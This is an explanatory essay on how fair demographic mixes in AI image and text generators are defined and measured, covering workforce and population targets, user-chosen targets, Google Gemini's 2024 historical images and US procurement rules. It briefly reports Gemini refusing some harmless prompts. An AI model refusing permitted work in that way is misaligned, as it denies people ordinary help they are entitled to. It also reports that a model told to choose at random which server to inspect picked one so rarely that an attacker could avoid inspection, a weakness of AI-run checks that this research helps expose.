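Using the same target for every job is also hard to accept for some attributes. If the attribute were age, a population target would require some chief executives to be children. AP-Bench doesn't score age, and Zheng and colleagues allow that a target based on people eligible for a role might be defensible. But evaluators would then have to decide whether eligibility means being an adult, holding a qualification or having relevant experience, and each stricter definition brings the target closer to the current workforce.

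An auditor can use population figures without calling them a target. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) compared pictures from three image generators with US census data. Each prompt gave a person's job, home area or surname. They used 50 examples of each and generated 100 pictures per prompt. They leave it to the public institutions that might use such an audit to decide what is fair.

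Their reasons are partly legal. The US Supreme Court has rejected racial balancing, which means adjusting university admissions so that the racial mix mirrors the surrounding population. Mucher and colleagues also warn that if a public body made AI companies meet demographic targets, it might be compelling speech, which the Constitution restricts. Publishing a comparison carries less risk. However, the admissions case concerned real applicants competing for places, and it is less clear how its reasoning would apply to invented faces.

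The choice of comparison affects which generator looks worse, even when the comparison is purely descriptive. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo was the furthest from the census figures overall, but it also produced the widest range of skin tones.

### The current workforce

The case for matching workforce figures is that someone who looks at many pictures of nurses would then get an accurate idea of who does the job. Image generators often don't match them. Smith and colleagues cite a study by Naik and Nushi in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of US workforce figures.

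Zheng and colleagues reply that a picture can accurately show what an engineer does, whoever the engineer is. The share of women among engineers results from schooling, hiring, promotion and sometimes discrimination, and nobody can separate the fair causes from the unfair ones using the figure alone. They would accept workforce figures for a simulation of a real workforce, but not as the default for invented characters.

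The choice of comparison matters most when results are broken down by job. If a model depicts every nurse and engineer as a woman, both groups are equally far from the share of women in the population. Compared with workforce figures, the nurses are much closer to the target and the engineers much further from it.

In *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026) describe the dispute as a conflict between truthful and fair distributions. About 10% of Fortune 500 chief executives are women, so a truthful set of ten pictures of these executives would include one woman. A set with equal shares would include five, and one based on affirmative action might include as many as ten.

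In a survey of what users want, 719 people in the United States first estimated the share of men or women in six categories, including chief executives, firefighters, nurses and thieves. Other questions disguised the survey's purpose. Each participant then saw 11 images of one category and chose the mix they found appropriate. Every image showed ten people, and the number of women ranged from zero to ten.

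In all six categories, the average choice was closer to what participants believed about reality than to an even split. Overall, 26% chose exactly the share they had estimated earlier, 5% chose an even split, and 12% wanted the less common gender to be the majority. Another 14% wanted only the more common gender, although they knew the real category was mixed. Women and men answered similarly, as did people with high and low scores on a test of sexist attitudes.

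The results for chief executives give weaker support to mirroring. Participants estimated that 80% of chief executives were men but preferred a share of about 66% on average. About 64% of participants wanted fewer men than they believed there were, while 12% wanted more. Richter and colleagues suggest that some participants forgot their earlier estimates. But forgetting should produce errors in both directions, so many participants probably wanted a partial correction.

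A truthful target also depends on which facts it uses. Women are about 10% of Fortune 500 chief executives and 33% of all US chief executives, and participants' average estimate was 20%. A generator that matched users' beliefs would show a smaller share of women than the national figure. And if pictures shift beliefs, as Kay and colleagues found, the generator's own pictures could change a target based on those beliefs.

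The experiment also asked about the mix within one picture of ten people. Someone who wants three women in a group of ten may have no opinion about how a generator should divide thousands of separate portraits. Richter and colleagues say users' preferences do not determine what is ethically right. They ask developers who depart from those preferences to be open about the values behind their decision.

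### Correcting the world, or copying the training data

Some researchers have suggested showing a disadvantaged group more often than it occurs in reality, at least for a time. Zheng and colleagues write one simple version of such a target by giving each group *a* a weight *w*:

corrected share of *a* = *w*ₐ × population share of *a* / Σ (*w* × population share)

A group's target share is its population share multiplied by its weight, divided by the sum of those products across all groups. If a group is 10% of the population and has a weight of 3, while everyone else has a weight of 1, its target share is 25%. A weight of 2 would give about 18%. Wanting to make a group more visible doesn't determine which weight is right, so anyone defending a particular weight has to explain what harm the extra pictures would repair and how many are needed. Giving every small group a higher weight would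 not work, because small groups are not always disadvantaged and large groups can still face exclusion.

A developer could also match the shares in the training data instead of using outside statistics. *Representative Language Generation* (Peale, Raman and Reingold, 2025) uses this idea to define a representative generator mathematically. For each group of interest, the probability of generating a member must be close to the group's share of the examples seen so far. If a third of the animals in the training data are cats, about a third of the generated animals should be cats.

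Matching the training data would at least stop a generator from exaggerating imbalances in that data. Smith and colleagues cite a case in which women were 25% of the engineers in the training images but only about 10% of those in the generated ones. But training data records whom people have photographed or written about, and matching it would still leave out any group missing from it. Peale and colleagues suggest that a developer could supply a dataset carefully chosen to reflect the desired values. The developer would then have to decide who belongs in that dataset, so the problem of choosing a target would remain.

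### Letting the user's location decide

Adobe's image generator Firefly has used the user's location to choose who appears in its images. This has practical appeal, because a school making a poster probably wants people who look like its pupils, and a worldwide mix might seem foreign almost everywhere.

Complaints on Adobe's support forum show how the policy can fail. In *alle fotos mit personen enthalten zumeist farbige menschen* (roughly, "all photos with people mostly contain people of colour"), the user itsf999 objected that the people Firefly generated did not look like the user's mostly White customers. According to the answer marked as correct, Firefly shows people with ethnicities similar to those in the user's region, but itsf999 replied that they were connecting from Europe. In *Bias in human images prompt* (2024), an Adobe employee logged in from Singapore reported the opposite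 problem, that Firefly showed the local ethnicity by default and offered no way to choose a multi-ethnic group.

These two people's experiences don't show how often the feature worked, but they do suggest that location is a poor guide to what a user needs, since a designer in Oslo may be working for a client in Lagos. With local targets, the company's worldwide output could also be very diverse while users in each region see hardly anyone from elsewhere.

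### Letting the user choose the target

In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) describe software that lets users set their own target. A user can ask for equal shares, real statistics for a country or the world, or a custom mix. For real statistics, a language model looks up the figures and gives its sources and a confidence score. In one example for doctors, it returned 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, with a confidence of 0.82. The software then writes a separate prompt for each group and divides the pictures among these prompts in the target proportions.

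Nizam and Davis tested this on 36 prompts. For the 30 that named occupations, they also compared the output of four image generators with a target of equal shares for light, medium and dark skin. Their error measure, the sum of the squared gaps from the target, fell by an average of 68.6% to 91.1%, depending on the generator. With their main generator, the share of people in high-status jobs who had dark skin rose from under 2% to 30%.

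Those results show that the method can shift skin tones towards a declared mix. Nizam and Davis measured only skin tone, not race, so the results don't show that the method can match a racial target such as the one for doctors.

Declared targets are suitable when people reasonably disagree about the right mix. Anyone can see what the user asked for and check whether the pictures match, and Nizam and Davis do not claim to know the correct target. But they still make some choices for the user in their software. For "a person suspected of a crime", they reject arrest statistics because these partly reflect policing, and use equal shares of six skin types instead. For jobs, the software defaults to employment statistics when they are available, although these partly reflect discrimination in hiring. Most people who type a prompt will never set a target, so the default will determine most of what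 they see.

A user could also choose to exclude a group. To check how well the controls worked, Nizam and Davis tested targets that gave most or all of the pictures to one group, and they warn that people could misuse such settings. *DiffusionWorldViewer* (2023) raises the same concern about an earlier tool that lets users edit pictures towards their preferred mix. The user's consent also does not cover other people who see the pictures.

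### A minimum share for each group

An evaluator could require only that each group make up at least, say, 5% of the people depicted. If the main harm is that some groups never appear, a minimum addresses it directly without specifying the rest of the mix. Evaluators can also use a minimum to judge extreme results without agreeing on a full target. In Balestri's test, for example, GPT Image 1.5's pictures of "a human being" would fail a 5% minimum for women, and Gemini's pictures would fail one for Black people.

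The evaluator still has to say which groups the minimum covers and why it is 5%. No more than 20 separate groups could each have 5%, and for Pacific Islanders in the United States, a 5% share would be about 26 times their share of the population. The rule is also weak for large groups, since a generator that drew 95% men and 5% women would pass. A user who asked for ten pictures would still have about a 60% chance of seeing nobody from a group with a 5% share.

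### No target at all

One argument for having no target is that an invented character has no true gender or race for a generator to get wrong. If people also disagree about every candidate target, a developer who picks one imposes a contested view on users who didn't ask for it. By this reasoning, evaluators should judge only single responses.

US procurement policy has moved partly in this direction. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed in July, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" among the practices it opposes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the order pushes companies to adopt the administration's own ideology. It also argues that the administration's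 wider AI plan targets measures meant to reduce racial and gender bias.

A generator produces some mix even when no one has set a target. If developers don't adjust it, the mix comes from the training data and from whatever later tuning they did for other reasons, and these can make nearly every programmer a man or nearly every chief executive a woman. The lack of an agreed target is a good reason to doubt that 50% is correct, but it doesn't support 97% either.

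Judging only single responses would also mean ignoring that a generator never draws a Black doctor, as long as each picture is respectful. Anyone who accepts this has to believe that the absence is harmless, or that no developer could correct it without doing something worse. The executive order doesn't go that far. It exempts ideological judgements that the user asks for or can readily see, which seems to leave room for targets that users declare themselves.

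## What if history or the prompt settles who should appear?

Every target considered so far assumes that the prompt leaves open who should appear. Many prompts don't, and a rule that improves the mix for open prompts can produce plainly wrong pictures for the rest. Google's chatbot Gemini became the best-known example in February 2024.

### The Gemini episode

Google switched off Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people about three weeks after introducing it. Some users had asked for historical figures and received pictures that contradicted history. Jung and colleagues mention the most notorious ones, which showed German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse. In Google's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, senior vice president Raghavan (2024) conceded that some images were "inaccurate or even offensive".

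Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, may well want a range of people, but someone who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get exactly that. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Google promised to test the feature extensively before turning it back on.

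The inaccurate pictures came from applying a rule about the overall mix of people to prompts where a single picture can be wrong. Suppose a product picks one of five ethnic groups at random and adds its name to every prompt that calls for a person. For "someone walking a dog", any of the five gives an acceptable picture, and the groups appear about equally often over many requests. For "a German soldier in 1943", about four in five pictures would show a soldier from a group that was absent from that army or extremely rare in it.

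A developer can also make the opposite mistake and treat an open prompt as if it had one right answer, for example by building a model that always draws firefighters as men. That mistake only shows up across many pictures, but one screenshot of a Black German soldier from 1943 is enough to prove that a model added variety where history had settled who should appear. Developers are therefore likely to get more complaints about too much variety than about too little, even if they make both mistakes equally often.

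### Three kinds of prompt that are not open

The right test depends on why the prompt is not open.

| Kind of prompt | Example | What one picture can show | What takes many pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user states the group | "a Black teacher in a classroom" | Whether the teacher is Black | The mix of women and men among the teachers |
| Facts fix the group | "the Founding Fathers" | Whether anyone has the wrong race or gender | How often the generator makes that mistake |
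| The past population was mixed but uneven | A member of a profession that was 5% women | Anachronisms or a demeaning portrayal, but not a wrong gender | Whether about 5% of the people are women |

A prompt can specify one attribute and leave others open. "A Black teacher in a classroom" specifies the teacher's race but leaves gender and age to the generator, so an auditor can check race in each picture and count the women across many pictures.

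The facts that determine who should appear can be recent. Jung and colleagues give the example of an athlete at the 2022 FIFA World Cup, which was a men's tournament. They argue that a test should not penalise a generator for leaving out women in this case.

When facts determine which group should appear, the per-response and population criteria require the same thing. Every pope has been a man, so the target share of men in pictures of popes is 100%, and a generator can reach that share only if every picture shows a man.

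A user may also want to contradict history, perhaps by asking for a female pope to illustrate a novel. OpenAI expects its generator to follow any attributes the user specifies, even if the result is historically inaccurate. That seems right for the user, but other people who see the picture may not know that the user asked for the inaccuracy.

### A profession that was 5% women

Suppose women made up 5% of a profession in 1900, and users ask an image generator for pictures of its members in that year. A single picture of a woman is consistent with history, because some members were women. But if half the pictures show women, the set overstates their share tenfold, and viewers could conclude that the profession welcomed women long before it did.

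No rule about the gender of the person in a single portrait gives the right result. A rule that rejected every portrait of a woman would leave out the women who were really there, and one that accepted them all would allow any proportion of women. The evidence comes from the whole set of portraits. If a generator drew women 5% of the time, only about one in 16,000 sets of ten portraits would include five or more women.

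A single picture of several people can mislead a viewer who takes it as typical. Five women and five men might have worked together somewhere, but ten colleagues chosen at random would include five women as rarely as the ten portraits would.

With such a lopsided target, the choice of distance measure can change which generator looks worse. The total variation distance from the historical mix is 0.45 for a generator that draws equal numbers of women and men, and only 0.05 for one that never draws a woman. By that measure, leaving women out entirely is a much smaller fault than showing too many. It is the larger fault under the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the historical mix from the generator's mix, which is infinite when the generator never draws a group present in the historical mix. An auditor who wants to prevent both faults could set a maximum distance and also require that some women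 appear.

Even a historically faithful generator would rarely show a woman when asked for a surgeon in 1900. A user would need 59 portraits to have a 95% chance of seeing one. A history teacher who wants pupils to know about these women can ask for "a woman surgeon in 1900" and get one every time.

A user who writes "in 1900" has asked about a particular time, so matching the historical share is easier to defend here than matching today's workforce is for a prompt that gives no date. The argument still assumes that the user wants something typical of that time.

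### Tests with a known answer

In March 2025, OpenAI tested how often its image generators produced the expected attributes for prompts such as "The founding fathers" and "A stereotypical Indian person". DALL·E 3 scored 92% and 4o image generation scored 97%. This is a per-response test because each picture is judged on its own. OpenAI wanted no variation on these prompts but counted variation as a success on open prompts.

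If a generator errs 3% of the time and the errors are independent, a user who submits the same prompt 20 times has about a 46% chance of seeing at least one error. At DALL·E 3's rate, the chance is 81%. Some of the remaining 3% may be labelling errors, since even a perfect generator would appear to err 3% of the time if the software misread 3% of its pictures.

Jung and colleagues chose a case in which history contradicts the stereotype. Six women programmed the ENIAC, an early American computer. The researchers asked for "A photo of a computer programmer for the ENIAC" and compared the gender mix with two references: equal shares, and the top 100 results from Google Images, most of which showed women. They measured the match with multi-group proportional representation, for which 0 is a perfect match.

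| Generator | Gap from equal shares | Gap from Google Images |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 with FairDiffusion | 0.03 | 0.32 |

FairDiffusion drew almost equal shares of men and women, but still too many men. It made the pictures more historically accurate only because the original generator had drawn too many men. Pushing towards equal shares in the same way would make pictures of popes less accurate.

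Jung and colleagues describe their historical reference as women only, but it can't have been. By their formula, an even mix would be 1.0 away from an all-female reference, and FairDiffusion's nearly even mix was only 0.32 away from theirs. The search results must have included a fair number of men, perhaps engineers who appear in the same photographs. A generator that drew only women would therefore not have scored 0, although Jung and colleagues regard all-female output as the accurate result. An image search is a convenient source for a historical mix, but it records which photographs people have put online.

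### A correction that leaves some prompts alone

Some researchers have looked for ways to add variety to open prompts without disturbing historical ones. In *FairImagen*, Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025) alter the list of numbers that Stable Diffusion converts a prompt into. Their method learns from example prompts, such as "a lady playing computer", which patterns in those numbers distinguish women from men, and removes them. It then adds back a random amount of these patterns so that the people don't all look neutral.

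Judging by the average fairness scores, the majority gender made up about 92% of the people shown for ordinary job prompts before the correction and 72% after it. FairPrompt, a simpler method that adds a chosen group to the prompt for each picture, reduced that share to about 63%.

Fu and colleagues then tried the prompts "a middle ages blacksmith", "the Pope" and "the King of France". FairPrompt added some women, while FairImagen's pictures stayed mostly male. The researchers conclude that FairImagen preserves a prompt's link to one gender when that link is strong and justified.

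The test doesn't show that the method can tell a justified link from an unjustified one. FairImagen has no information about history, so any link it preserves comes from the image generator's own associations. Those happen to be right for popes, but an older version of Stable Diffusion associated the ENIAC's programmers with men, and preserving that link would have been a mistake. Fu and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for prompts strongly tied to a culture or period.

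The three prompts also differ. No woman has been pope, but some medieval women worked as smiths, so a single female blacksmith is not an error. It is more useful to count how many appear in a large set of responses.

### Measuring the cost in accuracy

In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how much a general request for diversity reduces accuracy. They assembled 756 cases, each pairing a historical event with a type of participant. A language model used Wikipedia passages to label which racial or gender groups took part and which group was the largest. Two people checked 130 of the cases and found about 93% of the labels correct.

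The researchers asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion v2.0 for the faces of representative participants, with and without an added instruction such as "from diverse racial groups". The instructions reduced factual accuracy by 11.03% on average. DALL·E 3's accuracy about which racial groups took part fell from 64.9% to between 56% and 57%. The results for gender are less reliable than those for race because the published table gives both generators identical scores for one of the instructions, probably through a copying error.

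The 64.9% accuracy is the share of racial categories judged correctly, not the share of pictures that were right. Wan and colleagues check seven racial categories in each picture and record whether each is correctly present or absent. If everyone at an event was White and the picture shows White, Black and East Asian people, five of the seven categories are correct and the picture scores 71%. DALL·E 3 got about two and a half categories wrong per picture without a diversity instruction and about three with one. Most of the inaccuracy therefore occurred even without the instruction, although some of it may come from the labelling software, which can record a racial category that isn't in the picture if it misreads one face in a crowd.

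This way of scoring suits events where only one group was present. It works poorly for uneven populations, because a group counts as present whether it made up 5% of the participants or 50%. If 5% of the participants were women, a random five would include no women about 77% of the time, so the test would mark most pictures of five randomly chosen participants as missing a group. A picture with two women among five people would pass, even though women would be overrepresented. Checking which group was largest would not catch this, because men would still be the majority.

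Wan and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy by having a language model read Wikipedia passages about the participants and add what it found to the image prompt. Accuracy for race rose to between 68% and 70%, higher than with no diversity instruction. This probably overstates how well the method works, since the researchers had used the same search procedure to determine the correct answers. But it does suggest that a product can include a diversity instruction and still take account of the facts about a particular event.

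### Periods for which nobody has the figures

Most historical prompts don't name an event. *Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025) used prompts of the form "A person [activity] in the [time period]", with 100 everyday activities and ten periods from the 17th century to the 21st. Three image generators each produced ten pictures for every combination, 30,000 in all.

Some faults, such as headphones in the 18th century and a laptop in the 1930s, were visible in single pictures. The researchers' software flagged anachronisms in a quarter of one generator's pictures of the 1930s.

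No records cover so many activities and periods, so De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić asked GPT-4o to estimate a plausible breakdown of people by gender and race for each combination, as a baseline. They could compare its estimates with published statistics for education, farming and work, where the average error was 4.64 percentage points. Those statistics covered gender and continents but not race, so they could not check the racial estimates directly. The prompts also don't name a country, and a plausible racial mix for "the 17th century" depends heavily on which part of the world the user has in mind.

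The image generator FLUX.1 drew too many men cooking, which GPT-4o estimated was done mostly by women until the 20th century. It also drew too many women in scenes of education in the 17th and 18th centuries, where GPT-4o estimated a male majority. Adding women everywhere would have corrected the first error but worsened the second.

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić present their estimates as a way to find large discrepancies and decline to prescribe a "correct" way of showing the past. That caution is sensible because GPT-4o learned from much the same kind of material as the image generators, and the comparison will not reveal misconceptions they share.

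### The same mistake in text

Language models can also ignore differences that matter. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) treat Gemini's soldiers as one example of this wider problem. Another is Gemini's suggestion of the English actor Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China. They reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rest on the idea that a fair model treats all groups alike.

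Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets. The right answer depends on the group in half of the questions. Some sets concern facts, such as which groups US law allows an employer to prefer for a particular job. Others require value judgments, such as which of two insults does more harm, and the researchers state the values they assume.

Each model gets two scores. Difference awareness is the share of questions where groups differ that the model answers correctly. Contextual awareness measures how often the model is right to single out a group when it does so. Suppose a model correctly picks a group in 700 of 1,000 questions where groups differ, and wrongly picks one in 200 of 1,000 where they don't. Its difference awareness is 0.70, and its contextual awareness is 700/(700 + 200), or about 0.78.

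Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, the two fairest of the ten models by older tests, scored at least 0.95 on those tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

Wang and colleagues also instructed three of the larger models to avoid bias. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would now answer that neither gender was. Instructions that encouraged the models to notice differences also led them to report differences where there were none. The researchers doubt that any single instruction can teach a model when groups should be treated differently.

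Something similar happened with Gemini, where a general instruction overrode facts the model already had. The experiments date from late 2024, and developers have since replaced the models. Multiple-choice answers may also not reliably predict what a model does when it writes a story or draws a picture.

### The US rule on accuracy in federal purchases

President Trump's July 2025 executive order on "woke AI" gives as its first example a major AI model that "changed the race or sex of historical figures", namely the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order doesn't name the model, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* links its examples to the 2024 controversies over Gemini and Meta's image generator, Imagine.

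The order requires language models bought by federal agencies to follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking includes prioritizing historical accuracy. The order defines a language model as one that produces natural-language responses, so its main requirement does not clearly cover the pictures that prompted the order.

That December, Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued the detailed guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It required agencies to write the two principles into new contracts and to update their procurement policies by 11 March 2026. For image generators, agencies need only use the guidance "where practicable" when deciding which documents to ask for.

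The guidance is still in force. It lapses on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

Other agencies have since added their own rules. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, drafted a standard contract clause. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected, and some of the complaints concerned the clause's "unbiased AI principles", according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The agency then made some of the changes that commenters had requested. It issued the policy before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026,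 *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), and the policy took effect on 19 October, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. Four days later, Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Defense Department had sent its purchasing officials its own guidance on the two principles.

### Single responses or the mix?

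The demand for accuracy mostly concerns single responses. An image of a female Founding Father is wrong regardless of what else the model has drawn. Vought's guidance also requires agencies to let their staff report outputs that violate the principles, and requires vendors to accept that feedback. This kind of reporting suits faults that one person can see in one response.

The order's objection to "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" is broader and could apply to a mix. But it concerns what the developer did to produce the mix, and it doesn't specify which shares would be right. Deliberately raising the share of women among generated firefighters to half might count as manipulation, while leaving a generator at 97% men might not, even if the real share of men were much lower.

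If a model made women half the members of the profession that was 5% women, staff reports would not catch it, because no single response would be false. An employee might even report a response that shows one woman, though it is plausible. Vought's guidance lets agencies request the vendor's bias evaluations, which could reveal a skewed mix, but does not include them in the minimum.

### Who decides which prompts are open?

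All of this depends on sorting prompts correctly, and people can reasonably disagree about how to do that. The order groups Vikings with the Founding Fathers, but many women lived in Viking settlements, and archaeologists dispute whether some of them fought. The German army of 1943 included a regiment of Indian volunteers, and later programmers of the ENIAC included men.

History settles almost nothing if a single exception is enough to leave open who should appear. But if exceptions don't count, someone could claim that "a firefighter" is a prompt for a man. Whoever decides how many exceptions are enough therefore has considerable influence over who appears, and may present a political preference as a fact.

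The line between a fixed group and a very uneven one seldom matters. Suppose a minority made up 0.1% of an army. A generator that never depicts its members is off by 0.1 percentage points, while one that depicts them half the time is off by 49.9. Historians would reject the second generator whether they considered the minority absent or rare.

The difference between a prompt about a demographically uneven past and one that leaves open who should appear matters much more, but the wording often makes clear which it is. "A German soldier in 1943" refers to a particular army at a particular time. "A firefighter" specifies no fire service or period, so the share of men in any fire service, past or present, is only one possible basis for comparison.

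A prompt's wording can't settle every case. Someone who types "a Viking" might be preparing a museum display or advertising a fancy-dress shop. OpenAI's "stereotypical Indian person" prompt poses a different problem, because a generator that complies will produce a stereotype. Wang and colleagues say that deciding when groups should be treated differently is "no easy task". For ambiguous requests, they favour offering several options, as Google Translate does when a Turkish sentence could mean either "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor". An image generator could likewise offer a historical version and a freely imagined one.

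The disagreement is no reason to treat all prompts alike. A developer who applies one diversity rule to every prompt is also making a judgment, that every prompt leaves open who should appear. Hardly anyone would defend that judgment for a prompt about German soldiers in 1943.

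## Can a system that keeps no record of its other responses reach a target mix?

A stateless system can reach a target mix over many responses if it uses randomness or an input that differs between requests, such as the time of day or the user's account number. Without either, everyone who types "a picture of a firefighter" gets the same picture, so the mix for that prompt is 100% one gender.

An input that varies across requests may not be enough if it stays the same for each user. Suppose a product draws firefighters as women for users with even account numbers and as men for users with odd ones. About half of its firefighters will be women, without any randomness or record, but each user will see only one gender. Choosing the gender at random for each request avoids this.

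### The expected mix and the delivered mix

Suppose a system draws a picture of a woman or a man with equal probability, independently for each request. In a million pictures, there is a 95% chance that the share of women will be within about 0.1 percentage points of 50%. But a user who asks for four pictures has a 12.5% chance of seeing only one gender (2 × 0.5⁴). If the million pictures go to 250,000 users, four each, about 31,000 of them will see only women or only men.

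Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, use coin tosses to separate what a system is likely to produce from what it does produce. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that response *i* shows a woman, and let *x*ᵢ equal 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. After *t* responses,

expected share of women = (1/*t*) Σ *p*ᵢ

delivered share of women = (1/*t*) Σ *x*ᵢ

They call the expected share "bias fairness", because a coin's bias is its probability of landing heads. They call the delivered share "outcome fairness". If a system is equally likely to draw a man or a woman each time and gives a user four men, the expected share of women is 50% and the delivered share is 0%.

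A stateless system can set the expected share exactly by using the same probability every time. It has much less control over the actual share, because after three men in a row a fourth is as likely as ever. Over a million responses the difference hardly matters, so independent draws are good enough if the concern is what the public sees as a whole, but less satisfactory if each user's own series should be mixed.

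A system that returns several pictures at once can easily reach a target mix within a single response, without knowing anything about its other responses. If it returns four pictures, for example, it can draw two women and two men in random order.

### Why models make poor dice

Image generators and most language models already draw their responses at random. A generator that shows men 93% of the time does too, but with the wrong odds for an even mix of men and women. Language models are bad at following instructions that state the right odds, so a developer can't reliably correct the mix by giving such an instruction to, for example, the language model that rewrites users' prompts.

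Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models for random values from 15 standard probability distributions, making 1,000 separate requests for each. Ten of the 11 models failed a statistical test of fit on every distribution. One of the simplest tasks was to return one of two outcomes, with a 70% chance of the likelier one. Seven models missed the stated probability by 29 to 32 percentage points, about the error they would make by always giving the likelier outcome.

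Zhao and colleagues also had six models write prompts for an image generator, each describing a person in a coat. The instructions said that 49.5% of the people should be men. Across 1,000 separate requests, GPT-4o made 75.0% of them men and Llama 4 Scout only 2.8%, while the other four models ranged from 21.3% to 60.4%. GPT-4o never described a Hispanic person, although the target share was 20%. Llama 3.3 also missed a target unrelated to social groups, making 96% of the coats green when the instructions called for seven colours equally often.

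The models usually understand the instruction. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, describe a gap between what models know and what they do. For example, a model told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time can repeat the figure, but the probabilities behind its simulated tosses don't match it. To depict women half the time, a model has to assign the right probability to whichever words settle the character's gender, and reading "50%" in the instructions does not set that probability.

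Post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, seems to make this worse. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick a digit from 0 to 9 at random and answer immediately, then looked at the probability each model gave to each digit. Qwen3-8B gave a single digit a probability of 66%, and OLMo 3 7B Think gave one 69%. Before post-training, neither model gave any digit more than 14%.

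A likely reason is that much of post-training rewards the best single answer and, like the reward models used for images, does not reward variety. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which each stage of post-training made a model's responses less varied.

Gu and colleagues tried raising the temperature setting to as high as 10, far above normal use. The results still failed the tests, and the models increasingly gave answers in the wrong format.

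Newer models also failed. In a security exercise, Gu and colleagues told three of Google's Gemini models to pick one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. An attacker who knew how often the model inspected each server would hit the one it inspected least. With even choices, the attack would succeed 75% of the time. Against Gemini 3.5 Flash, it would have succeeded 99.9% of the time, because the model inspected one server in about one request in 1,000.

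The same researchers found that strong models could turn a random number into a draw from a simple distribution if someone supplied the number, so a model that can't generate random numbers can still use them. This suggests leaving the draw to ordinary software, which is good at it.

### Drawing the group before the model responds

When a prompt doesn't specify a group, a program can pick one at random and add it to the prompt. The image generator then only has to follow the prompt, and the odds the program uses determine the mix.

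OpenAI may have added a random attribute in this way when it changed DALL·E 2 in July 2022. That would fit its description of a technique applied "at the system level", but OpenAI did not explain how the technique worked. It reported that after the change, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. If that is a ratio of two percentages, at most about 8% of users could have said so before. The figure does not show what mix resulted.

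*FairT2I* (Sakurai and Sato, 2025) describes a method in which a language model lists the attributes that a prompt leaves open and the possible values of each, such as "male", "female" and "non-binary" for gender. The software then draws one value per attribute from a chosen distribution and adds these values to the prompt, which becomes, for example, "a portrait photo of a computer programmer, gender: non-binary".

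The mathematics shows what the method changes. Let *x* be the prompt, *y* the picture and *g* the group. Then

P(*y* | *x*) = Σ P(*g* | *x*) × P(*y* | *x*, *g*)

where the sum runs over all groups. An ordinary generator settles P(*g* | *x*), the odds of each group, as a by-product of its training. FairT2I replaces those odds with chosen ones and leaves the generator to draw a member of the group.

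The chosen probabilities can be equal, match real statistics, or fall in between. Sakurai and Sato make each group's probability proportional to its real share raised to the power 1/*T*, where a higher *T* shrinks the differences between groups. If 33% of chief executives are women, *T* = 1 gives 33% women, *T* = 2 gives about 41%, and a very large *T* gives nearly 50%.

Without the method, the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew a white man for each of nine firefighter requests. In a larger test, Sakurai and Sato made 210 pictures of chief executives and sorted them by their resemblance to reference pictures of 54 combinations of ethnicity and gender. White men made up 85.7% of the unmodified generator's pictures. When GPT-4o supplied the list of attributes, no combination exceeded 13.8%. The result was slightly less even than that figure suggests, because "White man" and "Caucasian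 man" were separate categories. Together they made up about 24%, which is still a large drop.

The method made pictures match their prompts slightly less well. Twenty people rated sets of pictures from 1 to 5. For job prompts, the average score for diversity rose from 2.79 to 3.92 with GPT-4o's lists, while the average score for matching the prompt fell from 4.08 to 3.79.

A random draw can only choose among the values on the list. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote the lists, it gave "female" as the only gender for 14 of 131 occupations and "male" as the only one for 21. Sakurai and Sato's own figures suggest that this version hardly corrected the pictures of nurses, although they say it overcorrected by favouring women. The five most common categories of nurse were all women with and without the method, and they covered about 94% of the pictures with it and 95% without.

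The list of options also determines the target mix. GPT-4o offered three genders for 109 of the 131 occupations, so equal odds would make a third of the people in those jobs non-binary. If the software can't identify which prompts leave these attributes open, assigning them at random will produce mistakes like Gemini's images of German soldiers.

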